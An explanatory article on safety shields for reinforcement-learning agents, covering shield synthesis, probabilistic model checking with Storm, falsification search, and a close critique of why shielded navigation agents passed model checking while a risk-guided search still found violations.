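# Safety shields in reinforcement learning and the violations that formal verification misses

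## What shields, model checking and falsification do

A safety shield is a component that blocks or replaces risky actions of a learning agent while the agent runs. In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually settles on behaviour that collects more reward. This process does not rule out dangerous actions, because the agent must try actions during training to discover their consequences, and even a trained agent acts only on what it happened to learn. A shield checks the actions from outside the agent, without requiring anyone to understand the neural network that chooses them.

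Model checking and falsification are two ways to test whether a shielded agent is safe. Model checking uses an algorithm to check exhaustively whether a model of the system satisfies a formally stated property. Falsification runs a directed search for an execution that violates the property. The two can give different results. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) applied both to shielded agents in two simulated navigation tasks. Model checking found no violations in either task, while falsification found 63 in one and 57 in the other.

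*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for reactive systems such as hardware designs, where it may be impractical to check the whole design but still possible to enforce a few critical properties. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at AAAI 2018) applied shields to reinforcement learning.

### A drone on a grid

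The standard example comes from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, Communications of the ACM, 2025). A drone has to deliver a package in a city divided into square cells, with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F. Some cells hold buildings. At each step the drone moves north, east, south or west, and a southwest wind may push it off course. If it chooses north in cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p. With probability 1 − p, the wind carries it diagonally into 5B, which holds a building.

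This description is a Markov decision process (MDP), which models an environment as states (here, the cells), actions (the four moves) and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. Labels on the states record what matters for safety, here "collision" on 5A and 5B. The MDP does not specify which action the drone takes. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

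A shield can enter this loop before or after the policy chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the shield computes the list of safe actions in the current state, and the policy makes the final choice from that list. This is easy to build because several common RL algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. In post-shielding, the policy chooses first, and the shield replaces the choice if it is unsafe, perhaps with a similar action or the policy's second preference. Post-shielding doesn't require changing the learner, so it also works with a policy that has already been trained.

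However, the policy may never learn to avoid unsafe choices, because the shield replaces each one with a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training. The fallback policy is the policy that supplies the action when the shield overrides the main one. The shielded policy is the main policy, the shield and the fallback policy acting together as one system, and the safe behaviour belongs to that whole system.

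### Computing an absolute shield

A shield has to block actions that lead to states where a violation can no longer be avoided. This requires looking more than one step ahead, because a car speeding towards a cliff may be doomed well before it reaches the edge. An absolute shield, which tolerates no risk, identifies these actions by treating the environment as an opponent. Könighofer and colleagues delete the probabilities from the drone's MDP and let an adversary decide where the wind blows. After the drone chooses north in 3A, for instance, the adversary may send it to 3B or to 4B, however unlikely 4B was in the original model.

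The computation then runs backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Begin with the set of unsafe states, the collisions.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has some response that leads into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 with the enlarged set until a round adds nothing new.

Cell 4A joins in the first round because both moves that the article draws there, north and east, can end in 5B. Cell 3A has to join as soon as 4B does, since the wind can carry the agent to 4B whether it moves north or east from 3A. When the set stops growing, it contains the unsafe states and all the dangerous ones, from which the environment can eventually force a collision. The states outside it form what game theorists call the winning region. From each of them, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in the region whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly those actions.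 The computation's running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a 100-litre water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 100. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litres a second, and every valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear. The computed shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93, a limit that isn't written in the specification. With no outflow, three seconds at 2 litres a second add 6 litres, which would raise the level from 93 to a safe 99 but from 94 to the forbidden 100.

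Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield of this kind guarantees the specification for any learner and interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, there is an environment consistent with the model in which allowing that action would risk a violation. If the starting state itself is dangerous, no absolute shield exists, and the practical remedy is a weaker requirement, such as a probabilistic shield, which allows an action as long as the estimated risk stays under a threshold.

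In the 2025 article's demonstration, the learning drone shares the grid with a second drone, which is modeled as trying to hit it. The shielded agent never violated safety, during training or afterwards, and it learned the delivery task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. This is good evidence that the construction works, but it doesn't test the model, because the demonstration took place in the same kind of grid world that the model describes.

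### The guarantee holds relative to the model

Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". If the model labels a dangerous state as safe, the shield will let the agent enter it. For example, a shield can keep a drone out of every state labelled "collision", but the drone may still hit a building that its camera fails to recognise.

Alshiekh and colleagues derive their shield from a game between the agent and an abstraction of the environment. Any play in which the environment does something the abstraction excludes counts as a win for the agent. The proof therefore guarantees only that the system will not break the specification before the environment departs from the abstraction, so its value depends on how well the abstraction describes the environment.

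An abstraction is a smaller model that merges many concrete states into one. Shields need abstractions because a realistic MDP can have far more states than any algorithm can process, and many details, such as the temperature or the address on a package, have no bearing on collisions. A sound abstraction includes every behaviour of the real system, so any safety property verified on it also holds for the real system. It may also include behaviours that the real system lacks, which make the shield more cautious than necessary. If an abstraction omits real behaviours, a property verified on it may not hold for the real system, but the checking tool's output looks the same in both cases.

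### What a model checker takes in and returns

A probabilistic model checker takes a model and a property as input. Storm, which Le and colleagues used, is an established one. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes its workflow. Storm builds the full table of states and transition probabilities, reduces it, solves a system of equations over it, and returns either a yes or no, or the probability itself up to a stated precision. On request, it can also return diagnostic information, such as the policy that achieves the best value. When a property fails, a checker may also return a counterexample, an execution that violates the property.

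Properties need a formal language, and the usual one for MDPs is probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. A typical safety property looks like this:

`P<=0.01 [ F<=100 "unsafe" ]`

The property `P<=0.01 [ F<=100 "unsafe" ]` means that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps is at most 0.01. P sets the probability bound, F stands for "eventually", and 100 is the horizon, the number of future steps the property covers. A system that crashes at step 101 can therefore satisfy it. Another common form uses U, for "until". For example, `P>=0.95 [ !"unsafe" U "goal" ]` means that with probability at least 0.95 the system reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state on the way.

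PRISM's *Property Specification*, the manual page of another model checker, explains that a bound on an MDP has to hold for every possible way of making the open choices. Checking the first formula on the bare drone MDP therefore tests whether even the most reckless policy stays under 1%, which it usually will not. To check one particular policy, one first fixes the action it selects in each state. The other actions drop out, only the probabilities remain, and the result is the induced Markov chain. Under a policy that flies north in 4A, the chain moves from 4A to 4B with probability p and to the building with probability 1 − p. If p is 0.95, this policy fails the first formula from 4A because it has a 5% chance of reaching the building in a single step.

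Volk and colleagues illustrate the difference with a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The players' only choice is which fruit to take when the die shows a basket. The highest probability of winning under any policy is 0.6314. They then fix a policy that achieves this and use its induced chain to compute the probability that the players pick all the cherries in time. This is 0.7726, compared with 0.9121 for a policy that aims for cherries. A probability from a model checker is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which policy and property it was computed for.

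The computed probability also depends on the model. When Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the die deviate from 1/6 by up to 1/36, the player's best chance of winning is 0.7961 if the deviations are favourable and 0.4315 if they are unfavourable. They remark that this small change matters far more than the player's strategy. The checker computes each number correctly for the die it is given, but the computation cannot show whether that die matches the real one.

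### Falsification and its asymmetry with proof

Lecture slides from the University of Trieste describe falsification as finding one input for which the system violates a property, whereas verification has to show that the property holds for all inputs. Inputs here include starting states, noise and uncertain parameters. For the drone, a falsifier would try starting cells and sequences of gusts, measure how close each flight comes to a wall, and then try conditions similar to those of the flights that came closest.

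The method needs no table of states, only a system that can be run. According to a Stanford AI Lab post, it gives up formal guarantees in exchange for scalability, because methods that depend on a system's internal design do not scale to the large neural networks used in practice.

In falsification, one genuine counterexample refutes the claim that the system is safe, whatever later tests show. A search that finds no counterexample proves nothing about the executions it did not try. Ten thousand flights without a crash may be reassuring, or they may mean that the search looked in the wrong places.

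A "genuine" violation is an execution that can occur and that breaks the property. A warning based on a risk estimate is a weaker finding. A single collision refutes a property only if the property forbids all collisions, so it can't refute a formula that permits a 1% chance of one. To refute that formula, the searcher has to show that collisions happen too often, and a search that deliberately looks for unlucky outcomes gives a poor estimate of how often they occur.

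### Four things one can check

"The agent passed verification" can refer to at least four different objects.

The policy alone is the simplest thing to verify. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) does this by fixing the policy, building the induced Markov chain and checking that chain. The result describes the agent without a shield, so it does not cover what happens once a fallback policy takes over.

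A proof can also cover the shield alone. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that in any environment that fits the abstraction, no policy acting through the shield can cause a violation. This is the strongest kind of result available, and it depends on how the designer computed the shield. Le and colleagues instead use a shield that overrides the main policy when a risk critic, a learned function that estimates the future safety cost of an action, returns a value above a threshold. The learned estimate can be wrong in any state, so building a shield this way provides no proof of safety.

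The third object is the shielded policy in a model. The main policy, the shield and the fallback policy together select an action in every state, so they form a single policy and induce a single Markov chain. If the shield has memory, as the tank's shield must to count its three seconds, the chain's states must include that memory. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) handles the general case by making each state of the chain a whole history. The model must also cover the states that the fallback policy reaches. The main policy may never have visited these states by itself, in which case a model built from recordings of the main policy would contain little information about them.

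The last thing to examine is the shielded policy in the real environment, meaning whatever it runs in, which for research systems is often a simulator. This can't be checked exhaustively. It can only be examined by running the system, and falsification is the organised way of doing so. A remaining violation, one that the shielded policy can still commit, may show up only here, even when the model checker works correctly, because the checker covers only the model and the violation can happen outside it.

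## Two navigation tasks where a shielded policy passed model checking and search still found violations

Le and colleagues released their experiment as a preprint in June 2025. The full MDP of most RL tasks is too large to check, so a developer has to build a smaller model from recordings of the agent, and that model covers only what the recordings contain. They propose checking this model with Storm first and, if Storm finds no violation, running a directed search for failures that the model left out. The last step is to add a shield, which reduces violations without retraining the agent.

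The shield test covers only the last of the paper's five research questions, but its numbers depend on all the earlier stages because it uses the same model-building method, checker and search.

### The tasks and the trained agents

Navigation2 and Maze run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In both tasks the agent has to reach a goal without colliding with obstacles or walls. The drone in the earlier example moved between 36 cells, but this agent can be at any position and choose from a continuous range of movements. The result of each movement is partly random. The environments encode the safety rule directly, so a collision shows up immediately.

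The third task is insulin dosing for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The simulation covers 24 hours, with 144 glucose measurements taken 10 minutes apart. The agent chooses a dose between 0 and 10 milliunits, in steps of 0.5, based on current and past glucose, meals and absorption in the gut. It should keep glucose between 65 and 105 mg/dL. Harm is delayed in this task, because several doses that are each slightly too high may together cause hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), though no single dose looks like the mistake.

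Le and colleagues trained an agent for each task with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward, with a bonus for varied choices. They describe the agents as well trained. After training, each agent's policy stays fixed and serves as the main policy throughout.

### Turning recordings into a graph

The pipeline takes a fixed set of recorded steps. Each record contains a state, the action taken, the next state, the reward, a safety cost and a marker for whether the episode ended. The safety cost is positive when a step breaks a constraint and zero otherwise.

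Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summarization (CAPS) turns these records into a graph. It was originally designed to explain an agent's behaviour to people, and Le and colleagues chose it because they want a developer to be able to read a failing path. CAPS clusters similar states with an algorithm called CLTree, which builds a decision tree that separates the clusters by simple tests on the state's variables, such as whether a coordinate is below some value. Each cluster becomes a node. An edge runs from one node to another if the main policy made that move in the recordings, and its probability is the share of recorded moves out of the first node that went to the second. For example, if the agent left a cluster 200 times and went to a particular neighbour on 180 of them, the edge to that neighbour has probability 0.9.

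The graph is an abstraction that estimates the Markov chain induced by the main policy, and the way CAPS builds it does not guarantee that it is sound. A move that never occurs in the recordings gets no edge, even if it is dangerous. Le and colleagues acknowledge that a pass from Storm does not show the policy to be safe, but their completeness theorem assumes that the graph covers or flags every unsafe trajectory.

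### The risk critic and the formula that Storm checks

A safety check on the graph also requires a decision about which nodes are unsafe. Le and colleagues base that decision on the risk critic, which estimates this quantity for action a in state s:

`Q_risk(s, a) = E[ sum over t from 0 to T of γ^t · c(s_t, a_t) ]`

Here, c is the safety cost of each step, T is the horizon, and E is the average over the ways the episode could continue. The discount factor γ gives less weight to later costs. Suppose a collision has a safety cost of 1 and γ is 0.9. An action that certainly leads to a collision three steps later has a risk of 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the collision happens only half the time, the risk is about 0.36. A low risk can therefore mean that harm is unlikely, or only that it is many steps away.

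Nobody can compute this average exactly without a full model of the environment, so the critic learns it from sampled steps. Training adjusts the critic to make the following error small:

`½ · ( Q_risk(s_t, a_t) − ( c(s_t, a_t) + γ · E[ Q_risk(s_t+1, a_t+1) ] ) )²`

The error compares the critic's value for the current step with the cost of that step plus the discounted value of the next step. Both estimate the same quantity, so they would agree if the critic were perfect. Because the main policy chooses the next action a_t+1, the critic estimates the danger of continuing with the main policy, which may differ from the danger of switching to a fallback policy.

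Le and colleagues attach a risk estimate to every node of the graph and label a node unsafe if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Storm then checks a PCTL formula of this form:

`P>=p [ !"unsafe" U "goal" ]`

This is the "until" form introduced earlier, with "unsafe" now marking nodes of the graph. An example in the paper sets p to 0.95 and limits the number of steps. The agent can fail by entering unsafe nodes too often or by never reaching the goal. If 10% of the recorded moves out of the starting node lead directly to an unsafe node, the formula fails at p = 0.95 regardless of the rest of the graph.

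When the formula fails, Storm returns a counterexample, a sequence of nodes that leads to an unsafe one. CAPS displays the sequence in red, with a short description and a risk estimate at each node. A counterexample does not prove that the policy is unsafe, because the label "unsafe" rests on a learned estimate, and a path through clusters can join recorded moves that no single run could make one after another. Le and colleagues therefore overstate the finding when they write that it establishes "with certainty" that the policy is unsafe.

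### How the search looks for violations

In the intended use, the search runs only if Storm reports no violation. It goes through these steps:

1. Rank the recorded states by the risk estimates from the model-checking stage, and take the N riskiest as starting points.
2. Let the main policy choose an action in the current state, and compute how unfamiliar that state and action are.
3. If they resemble the recorded data, alter the state and return to step 2. Do this at most L times.
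4. Compute the risk critic's estimate for the resulting state and action. If it exceeds a threshold α, record a violation and move on to the next starting point.
5. Otherwise, carry out the action in the simulator and continue from step 2, until the episode ends.

The score in step 2 comes from five encoders, neural networks that each turn a state and an action into a list of numbers. The score is the largest squared distance between the outputs of any two of them:

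`Uncertainty(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖ E_i(s, a) − E_j(s, a) ‖²`

Training makes the encoders agree on the kind of data they have seen, but their outputs tend to differ more on unfamiliar data. For example, if the two outputs farthest apart are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), the score is 0.3² + 0.4², which is 0.25. With a threshold of 0.1, the search would treat this state as unfamiliar and leave it unchanged. If the score were 0.05, the search would treat the state as familiar and alter it.

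The alteration in step 3 follows a gradient, the direction in which a quantity grows fastest:

`s' = s + η · ∇_s | Q_target(s_next) − Q(s, a) |²`

`Q_target(s_next) = r + γ · max over a' of Q(s_next, a')`

Q is the agent's own estimate of future reward, r is the reward just received, and η sets the size of the alteration. (Le and colleagues write α for both this step size and the risk threshold.) The squared difference measures how much the agent's prediction for the present state disagrees with the reward it then receives and its prediction one step later. If the agent expects a total reward of 10 but receives 1 and then expects only 6 more, its value estimates are unreliable around that state. The formula pushes the state towards states where this mismatch is larger, on the reasoning that an agent is more likely to make mistakes where it predicts badly.

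The mutation formula, as written, has no term for risk, but the search uses risk to select its starting points and to decide what to record. Le and colleagues use an example from diabetes to justify combining the two signals. A search for unfamiliar states alone would explore wherever glucose readings vary a lot, and ordinary RL would seek better glucose control. Their search should find a meal after exercise that never occurs in the recordings, where the data are sparse and hypoglycaemia is a real possibility.

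Step 4 defines "violation" for the results. The search records one when the critic's estimate is high enough, even if the agent has not hit anything.

### The shield and its fallback policy

The shield works by post-shielding and uses the same risk critic. It overrides the main policy's action if

`Q_risk(s, a) > ε`

where ε is a safety threshold. The critic thus does three jobs in this experiment: it supplies the unsafe labels for Storm, it decides which states the search records, and it triggers the shield.

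Le and colleagues train the fallback policy indirectly. They first train an adversary, a policy that seeks out danger by maximising the expected safety cost. They then train the fallback policy to behave as differently from the adversary as possible:

`π_safe = argmax over π of KL( π ‖ π_adv )`

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In a given state, it is zero if the two policies choose each action with the same probability, and it grows as the fallback policy favours actions that the adversary rarely takes.

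The idea is plausible, but the objective contains no safety cost of its own, so an action that the adversary avoids isn't necessarily safe. In a corridor with obstacles on both sides, for example, the adversary might always steer left because the left obstacle is closer. A hard right turn is very unlike the adversary's behaviour, but it also ends in a collision. How well the fallback policy works therefore has to be measured, and Le and colleagues report no separate test of it.

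After adding the shield, they rebuild the CAPS graph. They label each edge a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which policy chose the action, and the policy that chose most of the actions in a node counts as dominant there. The labels show developers where the shield steps in. The new graph is also meant to give Storm a model of the shielded policy as a whole.

### Results without the shield

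Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each of the three environments. The pipeline's rules call for stopping at that point, but Le and colleagues ran the search anyway to see what it would add. With a budget of 100 episodes, the search found 94 violations in Maze and 86 in Navigation2.

These violation counts are surprisingly high for well-trained agents. The search leaves a starting point as soon as it records one violation there, so a budget of 100 episodes appears to cap the count at 100. But the search begins in the riskiest recorded states and then alters them, so 94 out of 100 is weak evidence of how often the agent would commit a violation on an ordinary run.

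Le and colleagues compared their search with two other methods, each of which uses roughly half of its guidance. Uncertainty-based search explores states that the recordings cover poorly. DRLFuzz adapts fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many altered inputs to try to make it fail. It expands states with a high estimated risk, regardless of how well the recordings cover them. The combined search found more violations than either method in Maze and Navigation2, but DRLFuzz found the most in the dosing task, with 100.

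The dosing violations that DRLFuzz found were less novel, however. Le and colleagues measured novelty as the average distance between the violating trajectories and the recorded ones, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the data spread in each direction. DRLFuzz scored 5.8 in dosing. The combined search scored more than 49 in its standard setting and 534 when it could alter each state up to 20 times. Le and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the search reaches failures that could never have been inferred from the recordings. A high score could also mean that the search has left the range of states a patient could be in, and the score cannot be used to tell which is true.

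They also measured how varied the violations were, using the mean distance between pairs of violating trajectories. In dosing, the combined search did best, with 71.54 against 34.96 for DRLFuzz and 27.82 for uncertainty-based search. In the navigation tasks, the combined search scored about half as much as DRLFuzz, with 5.23 against 11.36 in Navigation2 and 0.15 against 0.30 in Maze. Le and colleagues suggest that some randomness helps in simpler environments. The shield test used only the combined search on these same two navigation tasks, so many of the violations it counted may be similar to each other.

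The combined search was also faster than uncertainty-based search, except in dosing with up to 20 alterations per state. The combined search found its first violation in a single trajectory in every environment, while DRLFuzz needed one or two. Uncertainty-based search needed six trajectories in Maze, and its runs took up to 398 seconds. DRLFuzz was the fastest, at 2.5 seconds in Navigation2 and about 22 seconds in dosing. The number of alterations allowed per state (1, 10 or 20) made little difference in Maze and Navigation2, where danger is immediately apparent, but more alterations helped in dosing.

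### The same checker on a different graph

Le and colleagues also tested how much Storm's result depends on the graph. They replaced CAPS with KMeans, a common clustering algorithm that groups states around a chosen number of centres by distance alone, and kept the number of nodes about the same. They then compared Storm's findings on the two graphs and measured the share of nodes in each graph whose action matched the main policy's.

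| Task | Violations found by Storm, CAPS graph | Violations found by Storm, KMeans graph | Action preserved, CAPS | Action preserved, KMeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation2 | 5–11 | 2 | over 83% | 60% |
| Maze | 5–11 | 0 | 51% | 36% |
| Insulin dosing | 5–11 | 0 | 37% | 25% |

(The range 5–11 covers the three tasks together.)

When KMeans was used for clustering, Storm found no violations for two of the same three agents. One was the Maze agent, for which the search recorded 94 violations. So Storm had already reported zero violations in this experiment before any shield was added, because of the choice of clustering algorithm.

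Le and colleagues attribute the difference to how faithfully each graph reproduces the agent's decisions, and they call safety analysis on the KMeans graphs unreliable. The numbers fit this explanation within each task but less well across tasks. The CAPS graph for dosing preserved the action in 37% of its nodes and still led Storm to at least five violations, while the KMeans graph for Maze preserved it in 36% and led to none. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ in other ways, but it suggests that matching actions is only part of what makes a graph useful for finding failures. Even the better method got the action wrong in about half of the nodes in Maze, one of the two tasks in which Le and colleagues went on to test the shield.

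### Results with the shield

Le and colleagues then switched on the shield in Maze and Navigation2 and ran Storm and the search again.

| Task | Storm, no shield | Storm, with shield | Search, no shield | Search, with shield | Fall in the search's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5–11 | 0 | 94 | 63 | 33% |
| Navigation2 | 5–11 | 0 | 86 | 57 | 34% |

A developer who relied on Storm alone would conclude that the shield had removed every violation, but according to the search, about two thirds remained. Both methods indicate that the shield helps. Their results differ on whether there is anything left to fix, which a developer needs to know before deploying the agent.

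The authors conclude that "shielding may help the policy mistakenly pass formal safety specifications". They take this as support for their pipeline's design, in which the search is a necessary second check when the model checker fails to flag unsafe behaviour. They also report that the shield effectively blocks the risky decisions that the critic identifies at runtime.

The result supports the pipeline's design in a way that Le and colleagues do not spell out. Storm found violations on the CAPS graph for all three unshielded agents, so the pipeline would have stopped before the search. Of the agents with a CAPS graph, only the two shielded ones passed and would have gone on to the search. For each of them, the search found more than 50 violations that a developer relying on Storm would not have known about.

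Le and colleagues are right to write "may", because their experiment shows that the shielded agents passed model checking and still had violations, but does not isolate why they passed. They did not, for instance, repeat the shield test with the KMeans graph or with more recordings. They also did not run DRLFuzz or uncertainty-based search on the shielded agents, so the counts of 63 and 57 come from a single search method.

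Le and colleagues left dosing out of the shield test. The simulator encodes the safety rule in Maze and Navigation2 but not in dosing, where a violation such as hypoglycaemia develops over many steps through delayed effects on the body. They say that this makes an effective runtime shield hard to train. They attribute the limitation to the medical task, not to their framework, and propose shields that take time into account as future work. The difficulty is real, but dosing was the only task in which a shield would have to act well before the harm appears, so the shield results cover only immediate dangers. The other limitation they name is that CAPS cannot yet handle agents that work from images.

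### A later version and the code

*AEGIS-RL* appears to be a later version of the same work. Its abstract describes a graph built from recorded trajectories, a probabilistic model checker such as Storm, a risk-guided search, and a shield that switches to a fallback policy. The method was tested on two MuJoCo tasks and insulin dosing. Wake Forest University has announced that the *Journal of Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* accepted the paper. The abstract repeats the claim that the search uncovers significantly more violations than competing methods, but it gives no figures for the shielded agents, so the 2025 preprint remains the source for the counts of 63 and 57.

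Le and colleagues do not appear to have released code for the experiment. They link to the insulin simulator and list their thresholds and training details in an appendix, so another group could attempt a reimplementation. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on explaining the behaviour of safe RL agents, shares some of the same authors and came with public code.

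## Why the model checker reported nothing, and how strong the evidence is

The shield reduced the number of violations the search found by about a third in both tasks, but it reduced the number Storm found to zero. Although Storm had found only 5 to 11 violations per agent without the shield, removing a third of them would have left between 3 and 7.

The two counts measure different things, so there was no reason to expect them to fall together. The formula that Storm tests also tolerates some failures. The paper's example bound of 0.95 allows 5% of runs to fail, so an unshielded agent that fails on 7% of its runs would violate the formula. With a shield that prevents a third of those failures, the agent would pass while still failing on 4.7% of its runs. That pass would be correct, and it could happen even if the graph were perfect. The main text doesn't give the probability bound that Le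 and colleagues used in the experiments, so it is unclear how much of the drop this tolerance explains.

The rest could come from gaps in the recordings, from merging states into nodes, or from the critic that the shield and the graph share. Le and colleagues name gaps in the recordings as a general weakness of their method and mention that abstraction loses detail. They test none of the three explanations on the shielded agents, so what follows is analysis, not a finding of the paper.

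### Failures that the recordings do not contain

CAPS draws an edge only for a move that occurs in the recordings. Suppose that an agent fails on a fraction p of its runs, and that the runs are independent of each other. (This p is a frequency of failure, not the bound in the formula.) One run avoids the failure with probability 1 − p, two runs both avoid it with probability (1 − p)², and n runs all avoid it with probability

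`(1 − p)^n`

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, a developer who records 100 runs of this agent has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of building a graph without the failure. Storm would then assign the failure a probability of exactly zero, and a stricter formula wouldn't help. To bring the chance of missing it below 5%, the developer would need 299 runs.

Le and colleagues adopted a method designed for much smaller samples. In *CAPS*, McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) recorded fewer than 500 timesteps per agent because they wanted a graph that a person could read. If an episode lasts 100 timesteps, that is at most about five runs, and five runs have a 95% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. Le and colleagues may have used more data, but they do not give the amount in their main text.

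Gaps in the recordings affect shielded and unshielded agents alike, so they explain the drop to zero only if the shield makes failures much less likely to be recorded. If the unshielded agent fails on 5% of its runs, the chance of recording no failures in 100 runs is 0.6%. Cutting the failure rate by a third raises that chance to only about 3%, which is not enough, but cutting it to 0.5% on ordinary runs raises the chance to 61%. The gaps can therefore explain the drop only if the shield works much better on ordinary runs than it did in the search. This is plausible, because the search starts from the riskiest recorded states and then alters them, which puts the agent in states where the critic and the fallback policy have had little training.

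The fallback policy also steers the agent into states that the main policy seldom visits, so few records may exist for them. If one in 20 real departures from a node leads to a collision and only 20 departures were recorded, there is a 36% chance that the graph lacks the edge for that collision. Le and colleagues rebuilt the graph after adding the shield, but they don't report in the main text how many new runs they used.

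A sound abstraction avoids this problem because it is built from a description of what the system can do rather than from its observed behavior. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses such an abstraction to check whether the probability of failure within k steps stays below a limit from every starting state. The abstraction gives an upper bound on that probability, so merging states can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it.

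Sound verification requires someone to supply a description of the system's dynamics. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) observes that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics. It also lists rare failures over long horizons as an open problem, because worst-case methods either miss them or badly overestimate them. Le and colleagues gave up soundness for a method that needs only recordings, which is a reasonable trade as long as nobody treats the pass as a proof.

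### Dangerous states inside a safe node

A failure can also be in the recordings and still disappear when CAPS merges states. Consider an invented node that contains 50 recorded states. In 48 of them the critic estimates a risk of 0.05, and in the other two, which lie right beside a wall, it estimates 0.9. The average is

`(48 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.9) / 50 = 0.084`

With a threshold of 0.3, the node counts as safe. Assigning the node the highest estimate among its states would give it a score of 0.9, and it would count as unsafe. The same 50 records can produce a pass or a counterexample depending on how the node's score is calculated, which has nothing to do with the agent.

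Le and colleagues do not state in the main text which rule they used, but the group's earlier work suggests an average. Shefin and colleagues attached the same kind of risk estimate to CAPS graphs and averaged it over all the states in a node. McCalmon and colleagues also used averages for the value of a cluster.

An average does little harm if the states in each node have similar risk, but CAPS does not choose its clusters to ensure this. McCalmon and colleagues choose the level of detail that minimises the sum of three terms: how badly the graph reproduces the agent's estimates of future reward, how much the agent's actions vary within a node, and a penalty that grows with the number of nodes, to keep the graph readable. None of these terms measures risk, although the reward estimates carry some information about it because a collision usually reduces the agent's reward. Two states with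 similar expected reward can still differ a lot in risk. The penalty also favours larger nodes, where a couple of dangerous states are easier to miss.

The comparison with KMeans supports this explanation more than it supports gaps in the recordings. When KMeans replaced CAPS, Storm no longer reported violations for two of the three unshielded agents, presumably with the same recordings. If so, those recordings contained enough for Storm to report violations, and a different grouping was enough to hide them. Whether the same happens with shielded agents is unknown.

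There is also some evidence that shielded agents are harder to summarise. Shefin and colleagues compared their graphs for Navigation2 with about 2,000 timesteps of real behaviour, averaging over five graphs per agent. The graphs matched 63.4% of the plain agent's actions, but only 34.25% for an agent with a fallback policy trained by the same recipe that Le and colleagues later used. The shielded agent's graph also has to show whether the main or fallback policy is in control, and it was right 59.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Attacks may explain some of the drop in matched actions, because the study also forced bad actions on its agents, and the plain agent's figure fell to 42.8% under attack. It isn't clear whether the shielded agent was under attack when the group measured it.

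The same study measured how far the risk values in the graph differed from the critic's own. The normalised error ranged from 33.2% to 62.8% across the five agents. Only the agent with this fallback policy had an error below 33.5%, the limit stated in the introduction. Even that error is large for a value used to decide whether a node is safe, although it matters only for nodes near the threshold.

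### One critic for the shield and for the labels

The policy can pass the check automatically because the same risk critic triggers the shield and labels the nodes. Here ε is the shield's threshold, τ is the threshold for an unsafe node, and we assume the graph takes its risk estimates from the actions the shielded policy carries out.

1. The shield overrides every main-policy action with an estimate above ε.
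2. If ε is no higher than τ, no main-policy action with an estimate above τ ever takes place.
3. If the fallback policy's replacements also score τ or less, then every action behind the graph scores τ or less.
4. Any average or maximum of those scores is then at most τ as well, so no node is unsafe.

The agent passes the safety half of the formula whatever happens in the simulator, though it could still fail the other half by never reaching the goal. As a test of safety, the check would only confirm that the shield had applied its own threshold.

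Because the shield and the model checker rely on the same critic, an error in the critic can get past both. For example, if an action has a true risk of 0.6 but the critic assigns it 0.1, and both thresholds are 0.3, the shield allows the action and the graph labels the node safe. If the shield and the checker each missed 10% of dangerous actions independently, only 1% would get past both. With a shared critic and the same thresholds, as many as 10% can.

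It is not established that this happened. The paper includes a graph of the shielded agent in Navigation2, which shows in red the high-risk nodes where the shield intervened. Some nodes therefore kept a high estimate with the shield active. This is inconsistent with the automatic pass if "high-risk" in the graph means the same as "unsafe" in the formula. The estimate shown might be for the action that the main policy proposed and the shield rejected, or the fallback policy's actions might score badly there. Storm can also pass a graph with unsafe nodes if the agent rarely reaches them.

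The search relies on the same critic as the shield and Storm, so all three miss a dangerous action that the critic rates as harmless. But the critic did rate the 63 violations in Maze and the 57 in Navigation2 as dangerous, so a blind spot in the critic can't explain why the search reported them and Storm did not. Possible explanations are gaps in the recordings, merged states and a difference between the thresholds.

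The search found high estimates with the shield active, even though the shield is supposed to override actions with high estimates. If the search's threshold α is lower than the shield's ε, then some of the 63 and 57 are actions that the shield allows by design, such as one with an estimate of 0.25 when α is 0.2 and ε is 0.3. If the search scored the fallback policy's action, then the fallback policy often failed to supply a safe one. If it scored the main policy's proposal before the shield replaced it, then some of the counted actions never took place. Le and colleagues print the search algorithm for a single policy and do not explain how they adapted it to a shielded one.

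### What the search counted

The figures 63 and 57 count high risk estimates, not crashes. *Recovery RL* (2020), the source of the two navigation tasks, defines a constraint violation as a collision with a wall in a version of the maze that uses camera images. The simulator registers collisions in both tasks, but Le and colleagues' algorithm does not use them to record violations.

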